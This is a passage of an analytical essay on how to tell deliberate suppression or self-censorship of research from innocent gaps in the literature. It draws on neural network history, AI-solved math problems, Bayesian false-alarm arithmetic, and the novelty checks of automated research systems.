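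*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) traces how three American groups' work ended, and the timing doesn't fit the familiar account that the book caused the field's collapse. By the time the book appeared, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had largely turned to adaptive filters, which clean up signals, and the group at the Stanford Research Institute had started building a robot that relied on symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules. Rosenblatt died in 1971. The book may well have put off newcomers, but it cannot have caused the departures that preceded it.

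Difficulty is a better explanation for those departures. Olazaran calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds back everything else. Hardware was another obstacle. A reader commenting on *the perceptron controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that early computers saved money by reusing one small processor for every task, while a network built in hardware would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

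Funders also played a part. Kube-Dojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which paid for Rosenblatt's work, later described how much more the defence agency ARPA gave to symbolic AI. Olazaran argues that the official verdict that neural networks had to be abandoned was a product of symbolic AI's success in gaining money and authority. But the effects of difficulty and money are hard to separate, because funders had good reason to prefer an approach that was producing results.

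Symbolic AI researchers who criticized connectionism, the neural network approach, published their reasons, and researchers who disagreed, such as Stephen Grossberg in Boston, kept publishing. Some people would call it suppression if the critics had set out to deny a rival funding, and Papert later addressed the question of whether he and Minsky had tried to "kill connectionism". Open criticism is strong evidence against secrecy but weaker evidence against informal avoidance, because a famous critique can make a subject embarrassing to work on.

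Several tests would still wrongly suggest suppression. Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland worked on neural networks through the 1970s, so a comparison between countries could suggest an American restriction. Widrow's filters used the same learning rule as his earlier networks, so some of the research continued under a name that a search for "neural network" would miss. The field's revival depended heavily on backpropagation, a method of training networks with several layers, which became widely known in 1986. The method rests on ordinary calculus, and several people had described versions of it years earlier, so an analyst who expects new tools to explain a field's return might conclude that somebody had suppressed neural network research.

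### Famous problems in mathematics

A famous open problem in mathematics has a name and an exact statement, and it usually appears on a list of such problems. Mathematicians discuss it publicly and publish special cases when they cannot solve the whole problem. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance as judged by language models, marks 243 of its 500 entries as having solved subcases and another 238 simply as open. Most of the rest have disputed solutions or solutions under review.

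The Riemann hypothesis shows how visible such progress can be. It states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, have a real part of 1/2. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes as the first result to rule out zeros in a whole strip. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis, produced with the company's Claude models. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) quotes the organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

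A lack of partial results is only modest evidence of suppression, however. Of ProofAtlas's 500 entries, 257 lack the "subcases solved" label. Even if no suppressed topic had partial results, a missing label would be only about twice as likely for a suppressed topic as for one of these problems. The ratio for an actual lack of partial results is probably higher, because the list doesn't fully review the literature and must miss some.

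Names and public discussion are better evidence, but mainly against secrecy. Embryonic stem cell research was well known even while the US government was restricting its funding. The mathematical problems differ in that people discuss mathematical obstacles, whereas the debate over stem cells was largely about the rules.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Leech and colleagues note that a mass release by OpenAI in October included proofs for 90 of ProofAtlas's top 500 problems. For these famous problems the traces pointed to the right cause. Mathematicians had tried and failed for decades, and progress came when the tools changed.

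The results also show how much a problem's intractability depends on the date. A funder who classed those 90 problems as hopeless in early 2026 would have been wrong about many of them by October. Only 21% of the results in OpenAI's release were counterexamples, so most of the problems had not stayed open merely because nobody had found a counterexample.

A list of famous problems is a limited test of the signature, though, because it contains only problems that people discuss. We cannot tell from it how many hard problems leave no such trace.

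### When better tools close many gaps at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Leech and colleagues, 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Publication dates alone would suggest that a ban had ended, because subjects that had made little progress for years all produced results on the same day.

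If papers on several unrelated subjects start appearing again at the same time, that would normally suggest that withheld work has been released, but a general-purpose research tool can have the same effect. Analysts will therefore have to be more cautious about such bursts from 2026 onwards than about those in earlier decades.

The dates of the work are a better guide. The plutonium letters were finished five years before they appeared in 1946, whereas OpenAI's model produced its results within weeks. Authorship also helps, because these papers came from an AI company, not from the researchers who had previously worked on the subjects.

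When new papers on a topic use old techniques, this ordinarily suggests that a restriction was lifted, but it can be misleading. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, which Bloom collects on a website. Many of those that AI has solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The obstacle to solving these problems was probably that few mathematicians had looked at them.

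Anderson (2026), a mathematician at Ohio State University, describes a small experiment that fits this view in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*. Anderson gave two AI models three problems from a public list in algebraic combinatorics, with no mathematical hints, and they produced solutions to two of them within a couple of hours. Both problems had been on the list since 2019, so they may have been more neglected than intractable. However, the time a model takes is a poor measure of how hard a problem would be for a person.

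Even rapid progress may not reduce the number of gaps. Willems (2026), who tracks the Erdős website, counted 224 more resolved problems than at the start of the series. The site added 229 problems over the same period, so the number unresolved rose from 640 to 645. An analyst who watched only that number would have missed this progress.

The new tools are also making mathematics less open. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that researchers have stopped ending papers with open conjectures, so that bots will not pick them up. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) has heard from colleagues who will no longer post papers on the main public preprint server, and now tells students to be careful about sharing unfinished work. These researchers want to protect credit for their work rather than prevent harm, but the effect on the corpus is a form of self-censorship. Mathematics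 has been a useful control because its researchers had little reason to hide their questions, but it may be less useful for papers written after 2026.

### Failed attempts that nobody publishes

Most open problems are not famous. The dataset that dlscience (2026) announced contains 890 conjectures from papers posted in about six weeks of early 2026, and few of them will ever have a name. A mathematician who spends three months on one without success usually has nothing to publish. The corpus then contains one paper that states the conjecture, whether nobody has tried to prove it, twenty people have tried and failed, or someone has succeeded and kept quiet.

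Lists of open problems only partly fill this gap. On 31 October 2025, the Erdős website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician had looked for a published solution and found none. A problem listed as open may therefore never have been attempted, or may already have been solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397, which AI solved, had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

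The same uncertainty affects estimates of how hard these problems are. One project used AI to screen 700 supposedly open Erdős problems and reported results on 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) distinguishes a problem's obscurity from its difficulty, and objects to reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate because some of the 13 were solutions found in the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 were open.

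AI companies, like mathematicians, tend not to publish their failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, but according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), it has not released data on which ones the model failed to solve. More than 3,600 problems therefore have a recent failed attempt that nobody outside the company can see. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." For their own benchmark, they chose 68 difficult Erdős problems in advance and reported every result. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best of five AI systems scored 3% and the others scored zero.

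Some new websites publish failures as well. Left to Solve, which invites people to point AI agents at a list of 57,410 problems, has a "graveyard" that lists abandoned attempts and why each was abandoned. TheoremDB also keeps permanent records of attempts. If such records become common, an analyst could separate problems that many agents have failed to solve from those that nobody has tried. The records need careful reading, because Left to Solve's results include known theorems and proofs of wrongly stated problems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. They also can't show the decades of human failures that nobody recorded.

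### Which signatures the innocent cases share

The table compares these cases with patterns that can also follow from suppression.

| Case | Sudden drop | Dense literature around the gap | Normal output elsewhere | Missing or changed terms | Sudden return | Best clue to the real cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-studied genes | No | Yes | No, counterparts in other species are neglected too | Yes, at write-up | Rare | Genes appear in experimental results but not in later studies |
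| Neural networks after 1969 | Decline, speed uncertain | Yes | Yes, in Japan and Finland | Yes, as adaptive filters | Yes, in the 1980s | Published criticism; researchers openly changed subject |
| Famous open problems | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, in 2026 | Names, lists and partial results |
| Obscure open problems | No | Often | No | Yes, attempts go unrecorded | Yes, in 2026 | Often none, unless someone logs the failures |

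A sudden drop is the least common pattern among these cases, though refuted subjects such as cold fusion would add a clear example. A dense surrounding literature is the most common pattern, so it is the least useful on its own for identifying suppression.

None of these studies shows how common such look-alikes are across a whole corpus. Stoeger and colleagues cover most human genes, but genes are only one kind of topic. Lists of famous problems leave out obscure ones. Luo and Evans measured how often holes in 19 disciplines stay empty, but not why. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to randomly sample gaps from many fields and establish the cause of each. For obscure problems, the evidence needed to do this was often never written down.

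## Combining the signals, and how often they give false alarms

Most signs of suppression also appear in topics that nobody suppressed, so an analyst who finds one has to work out how much it should change the odds of suppression. Historians face a similar problem with arguments from silence, which treat a source's failure to mention something as evidence that it never happened. Such arguments can go badly wrong. Pliny the Younger's two letters about the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 never name Pompeii, which the eruption buried.

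### What silence can support

Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out the philosopher Timothy McGrew's test for such arguments. The test assumes that the event happened and multiplies three probabilities: that the author noticed it, that the author mentioned it in writing if they noticed it, and that the mention survived if they wrote one. The product is roughly the probability that historians would have a mention. If each probability is 0.9, the product is 0.73, and silence raises the probability that the event didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, silence raises it only to 59%.

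Second-hand silence is even weaker evidence. The Victorian writer Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the historian Eusebius never reports that Papias mentioned them. Milstead points out that this argument needs six steps, three about Papias and three about Eusebius. If each step has a probability of 0.6, the silence raises the probability of Cassels's conclusion from 50% to only about 51%. An analyst who searches review articles instead of the original papers adds the same kind of extra steps.

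A search finds papers on a topic only if somebody did the research, published it, and described it in words that the search would match. If each of these three steps has a probability of 0.9 without suppression, a search would still find no papers on an unsuppressed topic 27% of the time. Even if suppression always removed every paper, finding none would be only 3.7 times as likely with suppression as without it. For a topic that few people cared about, the first step might have a probability of 0.05, and the ratio would fall to 1.04. Finding no papers is therefore evidence of suppression only to the extent that, without suppression, the research would have been published and the analyst would have found it.

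Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this standard doesn't fit the sciences of the deep past, where researchers rarely expect a particular trace to survive but still use absences as evidence. Brewer proposes instead that an absence is worth citing if it helps researchers investigate related hypotheses. A gap in the literature can do that by prompting someone to check whether the index covers the right journals or whether a law mentions the subject. An analyst can accept that a gap is worth citing and still think suppression unlikely.

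### From a signature to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 gap in 500 comes from suppression, and that a signature appears in 80% of suppressed gaps and 10% of other gaps (these figures are invented). Before checking for the signature, the odds that a gap is suppressed are 1 to 499. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, so a gap with the signature has odds of 8 to 499, or about a 1.6% chance of being suppressed.

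The table follows 100,000 gaps, 200 of them suppressed, and assumes that every further signature is equally good and independent of the others.

| Signatures required | Suppressed gaps that have them all | Other gaps that have them all | Chance that a flagged gap is suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 9,980 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 128 | 998 | 11% |
| 3 | 102 | 100 | 51% |
| 4 | 82 | 10 | 89% |

An analyst who requires only one signature gets about 62 false alarms for every real case. Requiring four removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 118 of the 200 suppressed gaps.

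### Signatures that share a cause

The table overstates the chance of suppression when signatures are combined, because one innocent cause often produces several signatures. When a subject loses its funding, papers become rarer, authors leave and citations decline. Suppose that half of the innocent gaps with the first signature also have the second, instead of a tenth. The second signature then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and the two together give a 2.5% chance of suppression instead of 11%.

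Two signatures are stronger evidence together when they have different innocent explanations. A database error can remove a subject's papers from an index, but it doesn't make grant holders rewrite their abstracts. If only 2% of innocent gaps with the first signature also had the second, the two together would give a 39% chance of suppression.

To learn which of these figures is closest to the true rate, researchers would have to establish the causes of many ordinary gaps. If the two signatures are independent, 1% of innocent gaps have both, compared with 5% in the correlated example. A sample of 100 innocent gaps would then be expected to contain about one such case or about five, and chance could easily hide the difference.

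Knowing the date of a restriction can help more than finding a second signature. Suppose the first signature is a sudden drop in papers, and a law on the subject took effect in a known year. Assume that if the law caused the drop, there is a 60% chance that the drop began when expected. An unrelated drop could have begun in any of 30 years, so its chance of matching is about 3%. A match is therefore 18 times as likely under suppression, and it raises the probability of suppression from 1.6% to 22%. Michel and colleagues' suppression index had this advantage because the dates of Nazi rule are known.

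However, the analyst has to pick the law before looking at the drop. With ten laws, wars and budget cuts to choose from, each in a different year, a third of unrelated drops would match one of them. The likelihood ratio for a match would then be at most 3, and the probability of suppression would stay below 5%.

Missing diplomatic cables show how tempting such matches are. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, studied US State Department cables from the 1970s. The electronic archive has the date, sender and subject of 128,026 of these cables, but not the text. Secret cables were more than three times as likely to be missing their text as the least sensitive cables (22% against 6.5%). The National Archives says that the department lost some cables while moving data between systems and that someone deliberately deleted others.

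Most of the losses date from 1975 and 1976, when Henry Kissinger was Secretary of State. The database has almost no cables from the first half of December 1975, when Kissinger and President Ford met the Indonesian president Suharto and approved his plan to invade East Timor. Other gaps coincide with a coup in Argentina and an uprising in South Africa. But a Secretary of State is involved in something controversial most fortnights, so a gap at almost any time would have matched some event. Souza and colleagues acknowledge that Kissinger's staff were handling many subjects in those weeks and that they can't infer a motive from the data. The higher loss rate for secret cables is better evidence because it doesn't depend on choosing an event to match a gap, though it could also have arisen if the department stored secret cables differently.

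### How common suppression is

The answer also depends heavily on the base rate of suppression, which nobody knows for research papers. Patent secrecy orders are a rare case with an official count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 356 new orders in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 45 in 2020. Squires (2026), in testimony for the Patent Office, reports about 475,000 new patent applications in 2025, 2% more than the year before. That implies roughly one order per 1,300 applications in 2024, compared with one in 25 during the Second World War.

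A signature with a likelihood ratio of 8 would give a 25% chance of secrecy at the wartime rate and a 0.6% chance at the 2024 rate. An analyst who tested a method on wartime patents and then applied it to recent ones would therefore get far more false alarms than expected, even if the signature worked just as well. Both rates are shares of patent applications, and secrecy could explain a higher or lower share of the gaps in the patent record.

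### Learning from cases with known answers

The 80% and 10% in the worked example would have to be estimated from gaps whose causes are known. Declassified archives, released patents and published word lists provide some. Souza and colleagues did this with declassified cables, training a program on most of them and testing it on the rest. The program found 90% of the cables that had been classified, and fewer than 11% of the cables it flagged were false alarms.

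Those figures look much better than the worked example's, but the difference may come mostly from the base rate. If half of the cables were classified, the program's flag had a likelihood ratio of about 8, the same as the invented signature's. If 1 in 500 gaps is suppressed, an equally good flag would be right 1.6% of the time. The program also had an easier task, because it could use the words of each message, which were its most useful evidence, whereas a missing paper has no text to analyze.

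Official labels can be wrong too. Souza and colleagues found hundreds of apparent false alarms in which a clerk or system had mislabeled a confidential cable as unclassified. Archivists also withhold documents for reasons other than secrecy, such as the personal information they contain. They had withdrawn the text of 410,539 cables, but only 5.2% of these had originally been secret, almost the same as the 5.3% among released cables.

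A larger problem is that known cases come mostly from restrictions that have ended. From 2020 to 2024, the Patent Office imposed 674 new secrecy orders and rescinded 81, and 6,471 were still in force at the end of 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies renew most orders year after year. If they tend to release the least important inventions first, the released ones will be a poor guide to those still secret.

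Computer scientists call the general problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list a disease only if the patient saw a doctor. A patient whose record lists no disease may be healthy or undiagnosed. Similarly, a gap that nobody has traced to suppression may have an innocent cause, or historians may have missed the suppression.

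We cannot tell from the records alone which explanation is more common. Suppose historians have traced 20 gaps out of 10,000 to suppression. If they have found every case, the base rate is 1 in 500. If they have found only one case in twenty, there are 400 cases and the base rate is 1 in 25. A gap with a signature whose likelihood ratio is 8 would have a 1.6% chance of being due to suppression on the first assumption and a 25% chance on the second.

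Bekker and colleagues correct for uneven discovery by weighting each known case. If historians eventually document half of all cases of wartime secrecy, each documented case stands for two. If they document 2% of cases of self-censorship, each stands for 50. This requires knowing or estimating those shares, and *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) notes that doing so takes extra assumptions. The method that Bekker and colleagues propose assumes that the chance of discovery depends on only some of the features that the classifier uses. That assumption would be hard to meet here, because a sudden drop in publication is both a useful feature for a classifier and one of the things that makes historians start looking. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of suppression that have never come to light, because they have no known cases.

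### From wartime secrecy to voluntary restraint

Because the best records come from wartime governments, a classifier would mostly learn to detect the abrupt drops in publication, vanished authors and missing early citations that mark wartime secrecy. It might still detect organised voluntary restraint. The physicists' committee that screened fission papers from 1940 and the Asilomar moratorium each had a start date and a defined subject, so papers could stop almost as they would under a law.

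Individual self-censorship rarely has a start date, because scientists don't all begin avoiding a topic in the same year. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of wartime cases, 15% of self-censored topics and 10% of innocent gaps. A flag would then raise the odds of self-censorship over an innocent gap by only half, and the absence of a flag would lower them by only about 6%.

Self-censorship may be the more common kind of suppression. Interviews by Kempner and colleagues suggest this, though they cannot establish how common it is. The researchers warned that informal limits leave "few markers by which to assess their effects".

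A fair test of a classifier would leave one kind of suppression out of the training data. Researchers could train it on wartime patents and Soviet genetics, then test whether it identifies the years when climate scientists avoided research on climate engineering. Splitting wartime patents at random into training and test sets would show only that wartime patents resemble each other. Souza and colleagues tested their program on cables from the same archive as its training data, and they claim only that it should work on similar records.

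### What a careful censor could change

The calculations so far assume that nobody is trying to mislead the analyst. A censor who knew about these methods could reduce a subject's output gradually. Suppressing a subject that averages 67 papers a year, with ordinary yearly variation of about 14, by 15% a year would remove ten papers in the first year, too few to notice. After five years about 30 papers a year would remain, and the decline would look like fading interest.

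To keep up the disguise, such a censor would have to let 211 of the expected 335 papers, or 63%, appear over those five years. That would be too many for a government that urgently wants to hide a subject. Gradual reduction is more practical for a funder who wants a subject to disappear quietly and doesn't mind how long it takes.

The censor could also publish minor papers as filler, to keep the count up while leaving out the important results. Similar papers can appear without any intent to deceive, as when the physicists' committee cleared harmless fission papers for publication. Filler takes up specialists' time, and other researchers may have little reason to cite it. But plenty of honest papers attract few citations, so an analyst could rarely be sure that little-cited papers were filler. A national censor would also find it hard to stop foreign scientists from publishing on the subject,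 which is a reason to compare countries where possible.

If evasion made the signature as rare in suppressed gaps as in other gaps, its likelihood ratio would fall to 1. The method would still flag about 10,000 of the 100,000 gaps in the worked example, but the flagged gaps would be no more likely than the rest to be suppressed.

The best-documented evasion is by researchers protecting their own projects. According to Kempner, most of the scientists whose NIH grants were attacked in 2003 assumed that their critics had found them with a keyword search, and NIH staff often recommended removing likely keywords from later proposals. One scientist began describing studies of sex workers as research on "women at risk".

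### Laws, editorials and surveys

Direct evidence of a restriction is stronger than any of these patterns. Suppose a search of laws, funding rules and editorial policies finds a rule against the topic for 40% of suppressed gaps and 0.1% of others (these figures are invented too). Finding a rule then has a likelihood ratio of 400, which raises the probability of suppression from 0.2% to 44%, or to 86% if the gap also has one independent signature. Finding none reduces the odds by only 40%, because many restrictions aren't stated in any public rule. An analyst should therefore look for a rule early, but shouldn't dismiss suppression if the search finds none.

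Laws are easy to find but can be unspecific. The Federal Register (2025) describes the rules for secrecy orders, but the Federation of American Scientists noted in its report on 2018 that the government had not released the criteria for imposing them. The law proves that some inventions are secret, but a reader cannot use it to tell which gaps in the patent record are due to secrecy.

Cancelled grants are more specific because each belongs to a named project. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that the NIH and NSF cancelled or suspended 7,840 awards in 2025. Research on LGBTQ people, diversity, vaccination policy and global warming lost a disproportionate share. Courts and agencies have since reversed some of the decisions.

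Editors sometimes state their policies. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, by Cory Clark and colleagues, cites an editorial in *Nature Human Behaviour* saying that the journal might reject or retract articles that could undermine the dignity of human groups. Individual rejections are harder to interpret, because reviewers who dislike a conclusion can exaggerate ordinary flaws, perhaps without realising it, and researchers with weak papers can wrongly believe they were censored.

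An experiment can separate the two. Clark and colleagues describe a study by Ceci and others in which ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them inconsistently. Clark and colleagues suggest auditing journals the same way, using manuscripts with identical methods but different results. They would also like journals to release the reviews of rejected papers, and knew of only one that did, *Meta-Psychology*.

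Surveys can uncover decisions that left no document, but people may not remember making them. Kempner and colleagues planned a survey but dropped it after ten pilot interviews because few researchers could easily recall deciding against a line of work. Informal rules often became visible only when someone broke them. Alfred Kinsey's studies of sexual behaviour and Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, for example, came under attack only after publication.

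Later surveys suggest that researchers commonly avoid some topics. Clark and colleagues cite a national survey of US faculty in which 34% said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to self-censor in academic publications. In Ithaka S+R's survey of late 2025, 20% of 4,003 researchers said they had avoided certain topics because of state laws or policies. The figure was 29% in states that had restricted teaching on subjects such as race and gender.

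The Ithaka S+R survey had a response rate of only about 3%, and researchers who had avoided a topic may have been more likely to answer. If none of the nonrespondents had avoided a topic, the share of all those surveyed who had would be below 1%. The differences between disciplines are more convincing than the overall share. Researchers in education and nursing were more likely to report avoidance than other social scientists, and mathematicians were much less likely. One would expect this pattern if the answers reflected the laws and not just general discontent.

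A SciOPS survey of a nationally representative sample of US academic scientists found that 55% had edited keywords in research proposals since January 2025. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* gives the same answer as "reviewed or adjusted" keywords, so some of these scientists may have changed nothing. Almost half had reframed topics, and more than a third had abandoned some research plans. In Kempner's survey after the 2003 controversy, a similar share had removed words, but only 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and another 7% had reframed their work. Dropping research may have become more common relative to rewording it, although the two surveys covered different groups and used different questions.

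These are percentages of researchers, not topics, so none can serve as the base rate in Bayes' rule. A topic becomes a gap only if nearly everyone who could study it stays away. If ten groups could do the work and each independently had a one-third chance of avoiding it, all ten would avoid it about once in 59,000 cases. But groups under the same law or funder don't decide independently, so the true probability could be far higher. An analyst with a short list of flagged topics could interview the people best placed to study each one and ask about particular projects rather than about censorship in general, which Kempner's pilot interviewees found hard to recall.

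## How automated novelty scoring reads a deliberate gap

Automated research systems propose ideas, run experiments and write papers with little human help. Most check whether an idea is new before spending computing time on it. Because these checks compare the idea with published work, a topic that people have deliberately left alone can look like a good opportunity. The risk will grow if developers adopt Luo and Evans's proposal to use AI to help fill gaps in the literature.

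### Three ways to score novelty

One way to score novelty is to search an index for similar papers and have a language model decide whether any of them is too close to the idea. Another is to embed the idea and existing papers and measure the distance between them. The third is to ask a language model for a rating. *ResearchAgent*, for example, has a model rate originality from 1 to 5. Earlier systems used the same components. *SciMON*, from 2024, had a model rewrite each idea until it was sufficiently different from existing ones.

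Many distance measures are based on the assumption that truly novel ideas lie in sparse regions of the literature, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025). *LigBench* (2026) uses a simple version. It adds 0.6 times the similarity of the closest paper to 0.4 times the average similarity of all the papers it retrieves, and converts a low total into a high novelty score. Suppose the closest paper has a similarity of 0.95 and the average is 0.62, for a total of 0.82. If someone had withheld that paper, leaving a closest match of 0.70 and an average of 0.60, the total would be 0.66 and the idea would get a higher novelty score.

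### The AI Scientist, step by step

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system for machine learning research whose first version dates from 2024. In one of its two modes, a person supplies the code for a simple experiment and a language model proposes variations on it. The model gives each idea a title and an experimental plan, and rates its interestingness, feasibility and novelty from 1 to 10.

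The model then has up to ten rounds to check the idea against Semantic Scholar, an index of papers. In each round it can write a query, read the abstracts of the top ten results, and either decide or search again. Its instructions are to be "a harsh critic for novelty" and to call the idea novel if enough searching finds no paper that overlaps significantly. They include no step for considering why no such paper exists.

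The system discards ideas that fail the check. If an idea passes, the system runs experiments on it, writes a paper and reviews the paper. The review form has a field for ethical concerns, but by then the system has run the experiments.

In the other mode, the system writes its own starting code and must search the literature at least once before settling on an idea. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from this mode to a workshop at a 2025 machine learning conference, and one scored above the average threshold for acceptance. All the system's experiments run on computers, where misreading a gap will usually do little harm. But Yamada and colleagues suggest the approach could extend to automated chemistry laboratories, and list dangerous experiments among the risks of such systems.

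### A deliberate gap in an invented field

Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, propose a distance measure that accounts for some fields being sparser than others. It calculates the average distance from an idea to its 50 nearest papers, then does the same for each of the idea's 100 nearest neighbours. The score is the percentage of those neighbours whose average distance is no larger than the idea's.

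Suppose researchers have published many papers on a family of techniques but agreed years ago never to combine two of them. The table uses invented figures to compare an idea that combines those two with other ideas.

| Idea | Average distance to nearest papers | Range among its neighbours | Neighbours at or below the idea's distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a popular topic | 0.12 | 0.08–0.20 | 35 of 100 | 35 |
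| In a thinly studied field | 0.40 | 0.32–0.45 | 60 of 100 | 60 |
| In the deliberate gap | 0.30 | 0.10–0.25 | 100 of 100 | 100 |

A plain average distance would rank the idea from the thinly studied field first. The correction ranks the deliberate gap first instead, because the gap is empty and the area around it is crowded. A famous unsolved problem or a neglected gene could score just as high for the same reason.

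Wang and colleagues tested the measure by pairing recent papers from leading venues with older, highly cited ones. It scored the recent paper higher in about 82% of pairs in computer science and 77% in medicine. This shows it can separate new work from work that has attracted many followers, but the test included no ideas that people had avoided.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran something close to an experiment on withheld papers in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, although they were not studying suppression. They had a language model rewrite 95 recent AI papers as 380 proposals that looked new. They ran each novelty check on every proposal twice, once with the original paper in the searchable set and once without it. They also ran the checks on 400 generated ideas that had no match in earlier papers but that researchers later partly realised.

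| Novelty check | Proposals rejected, original available (of 380) | Proposals rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| Filter by Si and others | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

ClaimNov passed 95% of the proposals once the original paper was missing. This is correct by the standards of the test, because none of the remaining papers contained the idea. But it means better novelty checks will probably approve deliberately avoided ideas more reliably. The filter by Si and others would stop most of these ideas, but only because it stops nearly everything.

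Liu and colleagues removed one paper from a pool of at most 20, which may not imitate real suppression well, because a ban can also reduce the amount of related work. The study covered only AI research. It also replaced each system's own search with a fixed pool, so the figures are weak evidence of how the systems would perform when searching a full index. A full search is also risky with CoI-Agent, which counts an idea as novel if the search returns nothing.

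### Searching for what researchers are unlikely to propose

The system most exposed to this problem is designed to find ideas that existing researchers would miss. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas. One model estimates coherence, which is how plausibly a set of these ideas would appear together in a paper. Another estimates availability, which is how well the set matches the past work of some group of authors. The system favours combinations with high coherence and low availability.

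Artiles and colleagues used only papers from before 2025 to rank 1.14 million combinations of three ideas, and kept the top 10,000. When they ranked by coherence alone, the list included 762 of the 2,424 combinations in the 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Most of the 762 had appeared together before. When the ranking also gave some weight to low availability, the list had fewer matches overall, but 40 of them were entirely new combinations, about three times as many as expected by chance.

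Artiles and colleagues warn that the availability score cannot distinguish combinations nobody has thought of from those a community avoids for ethical or safety reasons. They write that in fields whose results can also cause harm, a search for low availability could surface the avoided combinations. They therefore apply the method only to literatures where recombining published ideas carries little risk, and recommend screening the results before release.

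The warning applies most clearly where restraint has left nobody with the right background. If specialists still work separately on each part of a forbidden combination, the model might rate the combination as available, and the search would pass over it. One test measured how well the model matched new authors to ideas they had used in separate papers but never together. It ranked the right match above a wrong one about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

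A coherent combination that many authors could easily write about but none has published might therefore be a better sign of avoidance than low availability. But difficulty could leave the same pattern, because the data don't include failed attempts. Nobody seems to have tested the idea on known cases of restraint.

### Whether systems recognise why an area is empty

No published study appears to test whether an automated research system can recognise that people left an area empty on purpose. Several come close by examining whether a gap is worth filling.

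*Novelty-Aware Agentic Retrieval* (Han, 2026) presents a system that arranges papers in a grid of problems and methods and reports the empty cells. Of 20 sampled cells, 12 were plausible gaps. The check was small and did not cover why any of the gaps existed.

Other systems classify gaps but have no category for topics that researchers deliberately avoid. *SGHA* (2026) uses a language model to label each gap as "trivial", "known and open", "known and solved", or "novel". It would probably label an avoided topic "known and open" or "novel", and it keeps gaps with either label.

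Huang and Cao (2026), in *From Research Gaps to Theoretical Opportunities*, come closer to asking why a gap exists. They note that a gap may appear because evidence is sparse, studies define or measure things differently, or the search missed relevant papers. Their system can recommend more evidence, replication or no new theory, and it requires a named person to review its strongest recommendations. This caution could help with a deliberate gap, but they don't list avoidance as a cause, so the reviewer would have to think of it.

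Evidence on whether models can recognise difficulty is also limited. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a system on 33 unpublished ideas that experts had implemented. The system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline for 21 of them (63.6%). Guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Newer models may be better, but predicting that an experiment will fail wouldn't show whether anyone had tried it.

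*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested 22 language models and found that they often identified a question as open when asked for a yes or no, but obscured this in ordinary answers. More capable models judged more accurately, but their answers departed further from their judgements. Models also hedged more when closely related work existed, as it would around a gap in dense literature. A reader might therefore drop an idea that others had deliberately avoided, wrongly believing that someone had already done the work.

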